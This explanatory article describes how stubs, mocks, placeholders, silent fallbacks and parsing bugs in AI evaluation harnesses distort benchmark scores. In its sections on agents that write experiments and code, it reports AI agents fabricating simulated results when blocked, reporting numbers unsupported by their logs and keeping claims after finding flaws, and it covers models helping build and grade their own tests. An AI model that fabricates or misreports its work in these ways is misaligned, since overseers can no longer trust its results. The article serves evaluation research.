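# Placeholders, Mocks and Bugs Left in the Code That Scores AI Systems

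## How an evaluation harness produces a score

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Someone writes a set of tasks, and a program gives each one to the model, checks the results and reduces them to a score, such as "62% of tasks solved". Companies use these scores to compare models, and governments and outside testers use them to judge whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network.

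The program that produces the score is called the evaluation harness, or harness. Like other software, it can have unfinished functions, tests that never run, and default values that hide crashes. Many of these defects do not stop the harness from printing a score that looks like any other. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passes 35%.

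### One task, from file to published number

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. The transcript is the full record of a trial. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The scaffold is code that sits between the harness and the model, giving the model tools, instructions and repeated turns. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and the scaffold together.

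| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Task file | The author's problem, settings and success test | A record that the harness can load |
| Prompt | The record and a template | The exact text that the model receives |
| Tools and environment | Setup files | A running computer or simulated service |
| Model run | Prompt, tools, limits on time and turns | A transcript and a changed environment |
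| Answer extraction | The model's full reply | A short answer, or nothing |
| Grader | The answer or the final state, plus a key or tests | A verdict, usually 1 or 0 |
| Aggregation | The verdicts on all tasks | A rate, ideally with a margin of error |
| Publication | The rate and a description of the settings | A figure in a paper, leaderboard or safety report |

Harbor is a framework for running agents in isolated environments. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a directory containing an instruction file, a settings file, and separate folders for the environment, a solution and a test script. The instruction might ask the agent to repair a function that misreads dates. Harbor starts the environment and lets the agent work in it. When the agent has finished, the verifier (Harbor's name for the grader) runs the test script, which must write a number into a file named `reward.txt`. Harbor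 then aggregates these numbers across the evaluation. Any script that writes a 1 into that file produces a pass, even if it tested nothing.

The date task needs no answer extraction because the agent leaves its work in files, but the answer to a mathematics question is somewhere inside a long reply. The UK AI Security Institute documents a small example for Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework. The model is prompted to end its reply with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". If the scorer finds no such line, it records the attempt as incorrect. Otherwise it prompts the model under test to judge whether the extracted expression and the reference are equivalent, and gives a pass only if the response, after trimming and lowercasing, is exactly "yes". The full stop in "Yes." would cause a correct answer to fail, so the grading prompt forbids additional symbols.

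Even loading a question can involve converting its answer key. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, stores the right option as a number. Inspect's example code turns that number into a letter and, if it shuffles the options, has to update the letter to match. A mistake in either step would cause answers to be graded against the wrong key, though every question would still be readable and every answer could still be graded.

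Aggregating verdicts into a score also involves choices. Inspect's accuracy function counts a correct verdict as 1, a partial one as 0.5, and an incorrect or missing answer as 0, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer*. When each task is run several times, the harness can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

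Large evaluations run all of these steps with little human attention. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that takes an evaluation from a single command to a public leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 agent runs on nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Nobody reads that many transcripts, and they used language models to search some of them for problems. They also warn that scaffolds can fail silently and so understate what a model can do.

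A score measures what it is supposed to measure only if two conditions hold, which Zhu and colleagues call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test, which fails when a tool is broken or the environment offers a shortcut. Outcome validity means that a passing verdict indicates success at the task, so a faulty extractor or grader undermines it. Zhu and colleagues checked ten open-source agent benchmarks against a list of such conditions and found violations of task validity in seven and of outcome validity in seven. They chose the benchmarks for popularity and range, so these counts don't estimate how common the problems are across all benchmarks, but many people cite the ones they checked.

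### Stubs, mocks, placeholders and silent fallbacks

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, describe an older scheme with five kinds of stand-in (dummy, stub, spy, mock and fake) and note that developers commonly call all of them "mocks". A coarser division is enough for evaluation code.

A stub is code that stands in for an unwritten or unavailable function and returns a fixed answer.

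```
function grade(answer, task):
    # TODO: run the tests
    return 1
```

This grader passes every attempt. Documented cases of a stub this bare are scarce, but similar defects are easier to find. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, audited the code scorer of his own study after a first round of analysis. HumanEval, a set of Python problems, supplies a function named `check()` that runs the tests for each problem. The scorer defined that function but never called it. It also included the tests for a second benchmark, APPS, as text that it never used. A scorer meant to tolerate small numerical differences had no code to do so for programming tasks and sent them all to another scorer. Fetanat found that the defects in code execution could only create false passes. He withheld the affected results instead of publishing corrected ones, so the size of the error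 is unknown. He also dropped three trained models because the same faulty code had supplied the reward during their training.

A mock is a simulated version of a real component, such as a tool, a website or a database.

```
stock = {lamp: 3}

function buy(item):
    if stock[item] > 0:
        stock[item] = stock[item] - 1
        return "order placed"
    return "sold out"
```

If the task is to shop for a lamp, a mock shop belongs in the test because it avoids spending real money and starts each trial in the same state. The next example is a mock included by mistake.

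```
function run_tests(program):
    if DEBUG_MODE:        # somebody forgot to switch this off
        return pretend_test_results()
    return real_test_results(program)
```

A developer might write this mock to try out the rest of the harness without waiting for slow tests. It uses the same technique as the mock in the shop, but it makes the evaluation's published description, "we ran each program against its tests", false. The shop evaluation's description, "agents buy goods in a simulated shop", is still true with its mock in place.

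A mock that is an intended part of the harness can still contain a bug. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, runs each submitted program with a simulated input stream. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) found in *GVS5H* that one method of reading from the stream returned the first line of the input on every call, so correct programs that used it to read several lines failed. Of the 5,425 programs in their main set of runs, 371 used this method. The grader failed 86% of those and 18% of the others.

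A placeholder is any temporary value, text, data or code that somebody means to replace before real use. A silent fallback is code that substitutes a default or invented value when something fails, without reporting the failure. The two work badly together:

```
RUBRIC = "INSERT SCORING RULES HERE"        # placeholder

reply = ask_judge(RUBRIC, work)
try:
    rating = read_rating(reply)
on error:
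    rating = 3                              # silent fallback
```

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prototype in which one language model, the judge, rated codebases from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder string. With no rules to apply, the judge returned prose without ratings, and the harness recorded a 3 on every dimension. These 3s were closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system selected the placeholder as its best prompt. This is one incident in one company's field report, but it shows why replacing a missing rating with a plausible value can do more harm than a crash.

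Common evaluation frameworks handle failures partly by convention. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that when a model writes one half as a LaTeX fraction and the answer key has 0.5, the same reply can get different outcomes in three frameworks. One passes it using a judging model, one fails it on a text comparison, and one hits an error that the code converts into a score of zero. None of the three reports how often its rule for failures applied. Inspect's model-based graders handle failures more carefully, leaving a sample unscored when they cannot read the verdict.

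### How far a fault moves the score

Let s be the true pass rate, and suppose that a stub fixes the verdict on a fraction f of the tasks at v, which is 1 or 0. If the affected tasks are about as hard as the rest, the reported rate r is

r = (1 − f)s + fv

Suppose a model's true pass rate s is 30% and a stub returns a fixed verdict v on a fraction f = 10% of tasks. The healthy tasks contribute 27 points, so the reported score is 37% if the verdict is stuck at 1 and 27% if it is stuck at 0. The shift equals f(v − s), so its size depends on the model. For a model with a true rate of 90%, the same stub adds 1 point or removes 9. Whether the verdict is stuck at 1 or 0, the gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − f.

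The formula also covers silent fallbacks. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a text-matching extractor that could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the other 56% incorrect. With f = 56% and v = 0, the model could not have scored above 44% even if all its answers had been correct.

The share of tasks that are broken can also be used to check other people's estimates. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered the score of the agent they examined by 28 percentage points. Thirteen is 28% of 46, so the agent would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have solved every broken task. The figure is better read as an upper limit.

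Most faulty graders are wrong only some of the time. Let a be the false pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and b the false fail rate, the share of right attempts that it rejects. Then

r = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

With s = 30%, a = 10% and b = 5%, right attempts contribute 28.5 points and wrong ones 7, so the harness reports 35.5%. Anyone who knows a and b can work backwards:

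s = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

which here is 25.5 / 85, or 30% again. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to graders that are themselves language models, and trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It requires that a + b be less than 1. They also show that the same grader overstates weak models and understates strong ones, with the crossing point at a / (a + b). In the example that is 67%, and a model with a true rate of 90% would get 86.5%.

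The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it can magnify errors when the grader is poor or when the error rates come from a sample that does not match the model under test. In the example above, estimating a at 5% when it is really 10% gives a corrected score of 34% instead of 30%. For a grader with a and b both at 40%, underestimating a by the same 5 points gives 44% instead of 30%. Bugs in code are harder to correct for because they seldom affect results at random. The LiveCodeBench bug was triggered by a particular style of input code. Claude Fable 5 never used that style and lost no points, so no single value of b would have corrected the whole leaderboard.

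When a model gets many attempts at a problem, even a small false pass rate per answer can make the problem very likely to be wrongly counted as solved. Fetanat's main measure counts a problem as solved if a scorer accepts at least one of 32 answers. If all 32 are wrong and the scorer has an independent 10% chance of accepting each, the problem counts as solved 97% of the time. Real grading errors cluster on particular tasks, which lowers that figure.

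### Why the direction of the error matters

Whether a stuck verdict flatters a model depends on what the score counts.

| What the score counts | Verdict stuck at 1 | Verdict stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful tasks solved | Capability overstated | Capability understated |
| Dangerous tasks solved | False alarm | Dangerous capability hidden |
| Harmful requests refused | Model looks safe | Model looks unsafe |
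| Harmful replies found | Model looks unsafe | Model looks safe |

Faults in a harness can raise or lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated correctness by about 31 points because its random tests varied too little. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and then 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults and moved to a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic does not report the effects of the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from the fixes. *Position* (2026) describes a harness that recorded every script failure as a success because of a mismatch between two of its parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports an extraction bug that shifted safety scores by 32 to 41 points.

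Developers have a reason to look for a bug when a model scores surprisingly low on a useful task. But they welcome a low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, or a high refusal rate, so a bug that makes a model look safe is likely to last longer than one that makes it look less capable.

### Neighbouring faults outside the harness

A score can also be wrong when the harness code is sound. The answer key may contain mistakes, which an expert would need to correct. Or the model may have seen the test questions during training, so it can recall answers instead of working them out, and the test then needs fresh questions.

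Gao and colleagues compared the effects of harness faults and answer-key faults on the same runs. Besides the broken input stream, they found four problems out of 100 for which LiveCodeBench stored only one answer although the contest had accepted several. Repairing the harness raised the score of GPT-5.6-Terra, run with a scaffold that makes repeated calls to the model, by 12.6 points, and repairing the keys raised it by 2.8. Claude Fable 5, run in a single call, gained nothing from the harness repairs and 3.0 points from the key repairs. Together, the repairs reduced Fable 5's lead from 14.8 points to 2.4.

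The boundary is not always clear. One could blame those four problems on a grader that compares text exactly when it should check whether an answer is valid, and three of the four repairs were small checking programs.

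## How placeholders get into evaluation code and stay there

Most placeholders start as sensible engineering. Before anyone has written the grader, a developer building a harness wants to check that tasks load, environments start and results reach the right file. The developer adds a stub grader that returns 1 for everything, sees a column of 1s in the results, and moves on. The stub does harm only if nobody replaces it.

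### Other ways in

Sample data gets in for a similar reason. A team may wait weeks for a dataset licence or for experts to finish writing questions, and in the meantime a developer invents a few questions in the same format.

```
function load_tasks(path):
    if exists(path):
        return read(path)
    return SAMPLE_TASKS       # five invented questions
```

This code works once the real file arrives. If someone later renames the folder, the harness goes back to the invented questions without warning and prints a score for them.

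Developers often add fallbacks after a crash. For example, a long run might stop overnight because one reply contained no rating, so the developer changes the code to record a default value and continue. Wahi's prototype likewise recorded a 3 when a rating was missing, which kept its run going.

Copying code from a template can disable a check by leaving out a line it depends on. For example, HumanEval's tests never run if someone copies the definition of `check()` without the line that calls it. Fetanat's scorer defined `check()` but never called it, although it is unclear whether copying was the cause. Six of his analysis scripts also counted any partial credit above 0.5 as a full pass, so a program that passed six tests out of ten would have counted as correct. Copying tends to repeat a mistake across scripts in this way, and the mistake then has to be corrected in each one.

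### Why nothing stops them

Fetanat's scorer is close to a stub, and it remained in use through an entire first round of analysis. If a file defines a function but never calls it, Python still runs the file without an error. A scorer that counts any error-free run as a pass will therefore accept almost any file that loads.

Fetanat's repaired harness runs the full HumanEval prompt together with `check()` and gives credit only if an explicit success message follows the tests, so a test that never runs now counts as a fail. Adding the missing call alone would not have been enough, because a submitted program could return an object that Python treats as equal to whatever the test expects. He rescored the base model's programs with the new harness. The study lost its test-based results for the trained models, whose accuracy figures on code come only from two judging models that never used the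 broken part.

One author's account of his own code cannot show how often this happens. Fetanat knew about the fault because he audited the scorer, and a team that never audits its scorer won't know of any fault to report.

A stub that passes every answer on every task is easy to spot because the score is 100%. If the stub covers only a tenth of the tasks, the score is plausible, such as the 37% in the earlier example, and a developer testing a new model can't tell that it is too high without already having a good idea of what it should be.

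The harness's own tests might seem to offer protection. But developers often write such tests with mocks in place of the slow or expensive parts:

```
test "correct answers raise the score":
    grader = mock that returns 1
    check that run_harness(grader) gives 100%
```

This test passes even if nobody has written the real grader. Hora and Robbes note more generally that a passing test with a mock is reassuring only if the mock behaves like the component it replaces, and that it can stop doing so as the real code changes.

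### Do coding agents add more mocks?

Coding agents, in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision, now write some of these tests. Hora and Robbes measured how often agents add mocks. They started with 114,098 active GitHub projects and kept the 2,168 that were mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. These projects had 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. Hora and Robbes attributed 48,563 of these to agents because the author or co-author field named one. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it changed a test file and introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "dummy".

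Among commits that touched test files, 36% of agent commits added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of non-agent commits (40,966 of 158,326). The paper's abstract mistakenly gives these figures as shares of all commits; the correct shares are 8.1% and 3.4%. The ratio is larger across all commits because agents also touch test files more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13%.

Part of the gap comes from differences between projects. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors inside the same projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other authors. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible in size.

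The study does not show that the extra mocks do harm. It detects mocks by name, so it counts a simulated payment service and a pretend grader alike. Hora and Robbes inspected 100 of the flagged commits and confirmed mocks in 94, but they left it to future work to determine whether any were avoidable or harmful. A developer who uses an agent without crediting it is also counted in the comparison group, which may make the two groups look more alike than they are.

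The project with the most agent commits that added mocks was promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models. Of the 232 agent commits that touched its tests, 148 added mocks. These mocks may be justified, because the tool calls models that cost money and answer differently each time, so its tests need a stand-in. But wherever a mock has replaced a real component, the tests of this evaluation software do little to check that component.

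Written instructions do not fully prevent unwanted mocks. The browser-automation project browser-use tells agents never to mock anything in tests except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits there in which agents added mocks, and two of the five commits did not seem to involve a language model. Most projects give no guidance on mocks. Roughly 13,000 of the about 112,000 Claude Code instruction files on GitHub in October 2025 mentioned them.

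### Experiments that models write

An evaluation is an experiment, so studies of agents that run experiments are useful evidence of what happens when a model writes evaluation code. The evidence is indirect because the agents were writing research papers, not evaluation harnesses.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collects 201 open-ended research tasks in machine learning. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten of them, and in eight the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. The 80% in the paper's abstract comes from these ten tasks. With so few tasks, a 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, and the researchers chose the ten for their suitability instead of drawing them at random.

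The execution logs show that the agent often ran into an error, such as a software package it could not install, and then generated simulated results to fill the gap. It did so even when its instructions forbade fabrication. This is another case of the silent fallback, but here the agent both added it and wrote up the results.

Human reviewers noticed some of the invented numbers because they were implausible. One pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. If the agent had invented 0.5 instead, a reviewer reading only the paper would have had no reason to object. The judging models, which could also inspect the code and logs, found more cases.

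Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer agents 15 open research problems that scientists had drawn from their own work. Each agent ran experiments and wrote a paper on each problem, and a judging model checked whether the paper matched the code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the released judgments to calculate the share of individual criteria each agent met.

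| Model | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The best of the newer models do much better than the rest, but progress is uneven, with Claude Opus 5 meeting fewer criteria than Opus 4.8. A paper also fails if it misses a single criterion. Typical failures included a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and one that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

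Few of these failures were placeholders. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 1% of the checks for hard-coded values failed, compared with 52% of the checks that the code matched the paper and 38% of the checks that a number could be traced to its source. They then had annotators trace 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results rather than settings, 53 lacked support. Forty-seven of those 53 appeared in the agent's files as something else, such as the result of a different experiment. After correcting for how the sample was drawn, these misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The other six were missing from the files, though an agent may have computed them without saving them.

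Some of the misplaced numbers resemble a default that nobody replaced. One paper gave 0.1000 as a model's result, but the closest match in the files was a training setting. Another reported an overhead of 1.57 for a quantum computation, but in the files that number appeared only as a step's running time in seconds. Searching the output for the reported number would not have exposed either mistake. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

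Results from *MLR-Bench* and *Into the Unknown* cannot show a trend because the two papers use different tasks and define failure differently. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, testing eight combinations of model and scaffold on the same 100 research tasks. A judging agent looked for 45 kinds of failure in the resulting files. Stronger models invented fewer results. The judge found invented results in three runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. But in 72% of all 800 runs, the report described a method that differed from the code, and unsupported claims of this general kind were about equally common in all eight systems.

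A harness's documentation could likewise describe a validation of the grader that never took place. Giving a judge access to the files helps expose such mismatches, but not all of them. On 50 expert-labelled runs, a judge that saw only the transcript found 64% of the failures, and one that could open the files and run code found 81%.

One of Fei and colleagues' examples is much like a debug switch left in the wrong position. The agent was asked to search for a good error-correction scheme for a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, but ran it only if somebody turned on a particular setting. By default, the program returned a stored answer. A comment in the code explained this, so the agent had not hidden it, but a reader who stopped at the search function would have concluded that the program ran it.

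In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent found that its simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. It wrote in its review that the network was "almost certainly broken", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. A "TODO" comment above a stubbed grader can be ignored in the same way, because the harness still runs.

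In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a task closer to harness building, which was to build other agents. This means writing a program that connects a model to tools and checks its output. For each of the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on six unseen ones. Finished agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the example cases averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

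One recurring cause of the low scores was what Wang and colleagues call a hollow runtime, code that looks complete but does no work when it runs. Builders also fitted their products to the two examples and left out other requirements, so the 9.9 score does not measure how common hollow code is. Giving builders more examples or telling them to test the product changed the scores, but they stayed low. Showing that an evaluation harness works on a couple of tasks is therefore weak evidence that it works on the rest.

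### Models that help to build their own tests

A model can now help write the harness that tests it. David Gringras built the evaluation code for *Safety Under Scaffolding* mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he compared. GPT and Gemini models helped at some stages. He discloses this near the start of the paper and treats it as a threat to the results.

Gringras's safeguards included registering his hypotheses before collecting data and running every model through the same code. Fixed rules scored about 81% of the answers, and another company's model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the rest without being told which model had written them. Gringras also published the code and repeated the main analysis without Opus. The largest effect came from a scaffold that splits a question into parts and sends them to separate model calls. It lowered the safety score by 7.3 points across all six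 models. Without Opus, the drop was 5.6 points, and two much smaller effects of other scaffolds were no longer statistically significant.

The main result holds without Opus's answers, but the other five models' answers also passed through the code that Opus helped to write. Running all the models through the same code prevents special treatment, but a forgotten stub in that code would affect all of them. Publishing the code is the best of the safeguards against that kind of fault, provided somebody reads it. The extraction bug mentioned earlier changed scores by far more than the average effects the study set out to measure.

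Gringras also argues that a bias towards Opus should have helped it in every setting, but its score on TruthfulQA fell 24.7 points with the question-splitting scaffold. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bug in one scaffold would also produce uneven results. He rates the remaining risk from small choices about prompts, retries and answer extraction as medium, and asks for an independent team to replicate the work using code generated by a different model.

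In other studies, models also helped set the tasks and judge the answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol draft the materials for every task, then checked and refined each draft themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the tasks that started from scratch, even though it was one of the builders being tested. A DeepSeek model judged the tasks that involved changing an existing agent.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 draft the task descriptions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Opus 5 gained no obvious advantage, since none of its papers passed. GPT-6-Astra was the judge, and it also took the test and came first.

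To check whether that choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. OpenAI's models still came out ahead, so their lead is less likely to be due to an OpenAI judge favoring them. But the new judge passed 12 of the 30 papers, while the original had passed six. The sample was small, and both the judge model and the software around it had changed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that uses fixed rules, not a language model, to match each reported number to the agent's result files. It confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, against 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. These shares are lower limits, because the program misses many numbers that have a source. It confirmed only 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, although the judge had rated that model's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's.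 Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which were right, but not most of the others.

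## Faults in the prompt and in answer extraction

A harness builds the model's prompt and then finds the answer in the model's reply. Both steps mostly involve joining and searching text. A mistake in either rarely causes a crash, because a model will respond to almost any prompt, and a search that finds the wrong letter still returns a result.

### Answer options that never reached the model

BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. Many of its questions describe two people and then ask something the passage does not settle, such as which of them forgot an appointment. The unbiased choice is the "unknown" option, which may be worded as "Not answerable". David Gringras tried out three publicly available agent frameworks for *Safety Under Scaffolding* and found that the four models he ran chose "unknown" 0% of the time.

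BBQ stores its answer options in a separate field from the question, but the loader Gringras wrote for these frameworks copied only the question into the prompt. The models received an open question with no "unknown" option. In the main study, where the loader included the options, models called directly chose "unknown" on 96.8% of the ambiguous questions.

A score of 0% from four different models in three different frameworks suggested a fault, because the models were unlikely to have exactly the same bias. But the score also looked like evidence that agent frameworks make models much more biased, and Gringras writes that this explanation was plausible enough to convince anyone who did not inspect the raw prompts and replies.

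The question-splitting scaffold in the main study, called map-reduce, also dropped answer options. It splits a question into parts, and each "worker" call receives only the part it has to answer. A final "reducer" call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, then chooses an answer. Gringras traced 150 questions, some of which originally had no options, through the scaffold. He found option markers in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers.

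With this scaffold, the share of safe answers across the four safety benchmarks fell 7.3 points, from 75.9% with direct calls to 68.6%. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%. Scores improved on the one benchmark without answer options, which tests whether models refuse the right requests.

To find out how much the missing options mattered, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers out of 200.

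| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Map-reduce lost 173 good answers across the five models, and restoring the answer options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers, and Llama 4 recovered none. The 60% only roughly measures the options' effect, because the new prompt also told the workers to consider them. A smaller comparison was consistent with this result. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's scaffold lost 28 points, while a LangChain map-reduce chain whose workers also see the original question lost 4.

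Whether the dropped options count as a bug depends on what the score is used to claim. Anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold will get worse answers, so the 7.3-point difference is real for that use. We can infer little from it about people who ask open questions, because those questions have no options to drop.

A prompt can also disable the scaffold under test. Gringras considered including another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model. He gave it a benchmark's strict answering instructions as its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). In all ten cases he tried with GPT-5.2, these instructions stopped the scaffold from doing its work, but a harness would still have labelled the results as a test of that scaffold.

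### Requirements that appear only in the tests

Coding benchmarks can fail in a similar way when a test depends on a detail that the prompt leaves out. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, describes each function in words, but its tests call the function by a specific name. Suppose that a prompt asks for a function that reverses a word, and the test is:

```
assert flip_word("abc") == "cba"
```

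A model that writes a perfect function called `reverse_word` fails, because Python cannot find `flip_word`.

In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of code-writing models and measured the effect of leaving the function name out of the prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 257 MBPP questions 128 times each, first with the original prompts and then with the function name added. Pass@128 rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

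If a model has given n answers to a question and c of them pass, the usual estimate of Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all failures. With four answers, one of which passes, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

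When k equals n, as it does here, a question scores 1 if any answer passed and 0 otherwise, so the two results mean the model solved 32 and 204 of the 257 questions. Allowing 128 attempts normally makes up for occasional mistakes, but it did not help much when the model had to guess a name. The second run used new answers, so chance may explain a little of the 67-point difference, but it cannot explain all of it.

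The omission also affects Fetanat's comparison of a judging model's verdicts with test results on 421 questions, these 257 plus 164 from HumanEval. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the judge accepted at least one answer on 97% of the questions, but only 44% had an answer that passed the tests. Using the MBPP results obtained with function names in the prompt would raise the 44% to about 85% and shrink the gap from 53 points to 12. This is only an estimate, because the judge graded the old answers, not the new ones. Fetanat warns readers to consider the naming problem when interpreting these gaps.

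Fetanat's harness had accepted the reference solutions to all 421 questions. This was a sensible check, but it could not reveal that the prompt was incomplete. The reference solutions already use the names that the tests expect, and running them does not involve the prompt.

Other benchmarks have had similar gaps between the prompt and the tests. Anthropic reports that some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. In a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, some tasks asked models to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that stopped at the stated score failed.

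Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in all of many attempts. In Fetanat's run with the original prompts, 225 of the 257 MBPP questions had no passing answer in 128 attempts. The rule is less reliable for a small model, which still never solved 53 of the questions after it was given the names. But counting the unsolved questions would have given someone a reason to read the prompts.

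### The pronoun "I" as an answer letter

To score a multiple-choice test, code has to reduce each reply to a letter. For the three agent frameworks, Gringras wrote a scorer that fell back on the pattern `\b([A-Z])\b`, which matches any capital letter standing alone as a word. The table applies this pattern to two invented replies to a question whose correct answer is B.

| Reply | Original pattern | Pattern limited to A–E |
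|---|---|---|
| B | B | B |
| I can determine that the answer is B. | I | B |

Both replies are correct. In the second reply, the first standalone capital letter is the pronoun "I". The scorer took it as the model's choice, compared it with B and marked the reply wrong.

The bug affected only replies written as sentences, so its effect depended on the framework. On a test of factual knowledge about AI, replies averaged 765 characters with the OpenAI Agents SDK and one character with CrewAI, and CrewAI appeared to beat the Agents SDK by 48 points. After Gringras limited the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points. He attributes the remaining gap to the formatting of the replies too.

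The limited pattern can still extract the wrong answer. In the reply "A model like me uses attention, so the answer is B", it first matches the word "A", which is also a valid option. Searching for an explicit marker such as "Answer: (B)" is safer.

The harness also needs a rule for which marker to use when a response contains several. Llama 4 tended to reason at length and mention possible answers before giving its final one. Taking the last valid marker instead of the first raised its accuracy in one BBQ experiment from 76.7% to 93.0%. The rule made little difference to the other models, which mostly replied with just the answer.

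The main study's scorer checked each letter against the question's options, so the pronoun bug did not affect it. Gringras wrote the scorer for the frameworks later, under more time pressure, and left out that check. In his post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he writes that the 48-point gap almost made it into the paper. He found the bug by reading replies next to their scores, after repeating the statistical analysis with different choices had failed to expose it.

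### One model, three institutes, three scores

A parsing fault is easier to notice when someone else has run the same test. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason before answering. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples.

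The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the US institute measured 96.4%, the UK institute 94.8% and the Singapore institute 89.9%. The three teams then shared their code and logs and read transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their harnesses parsed the model's output and to limits on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it could write.

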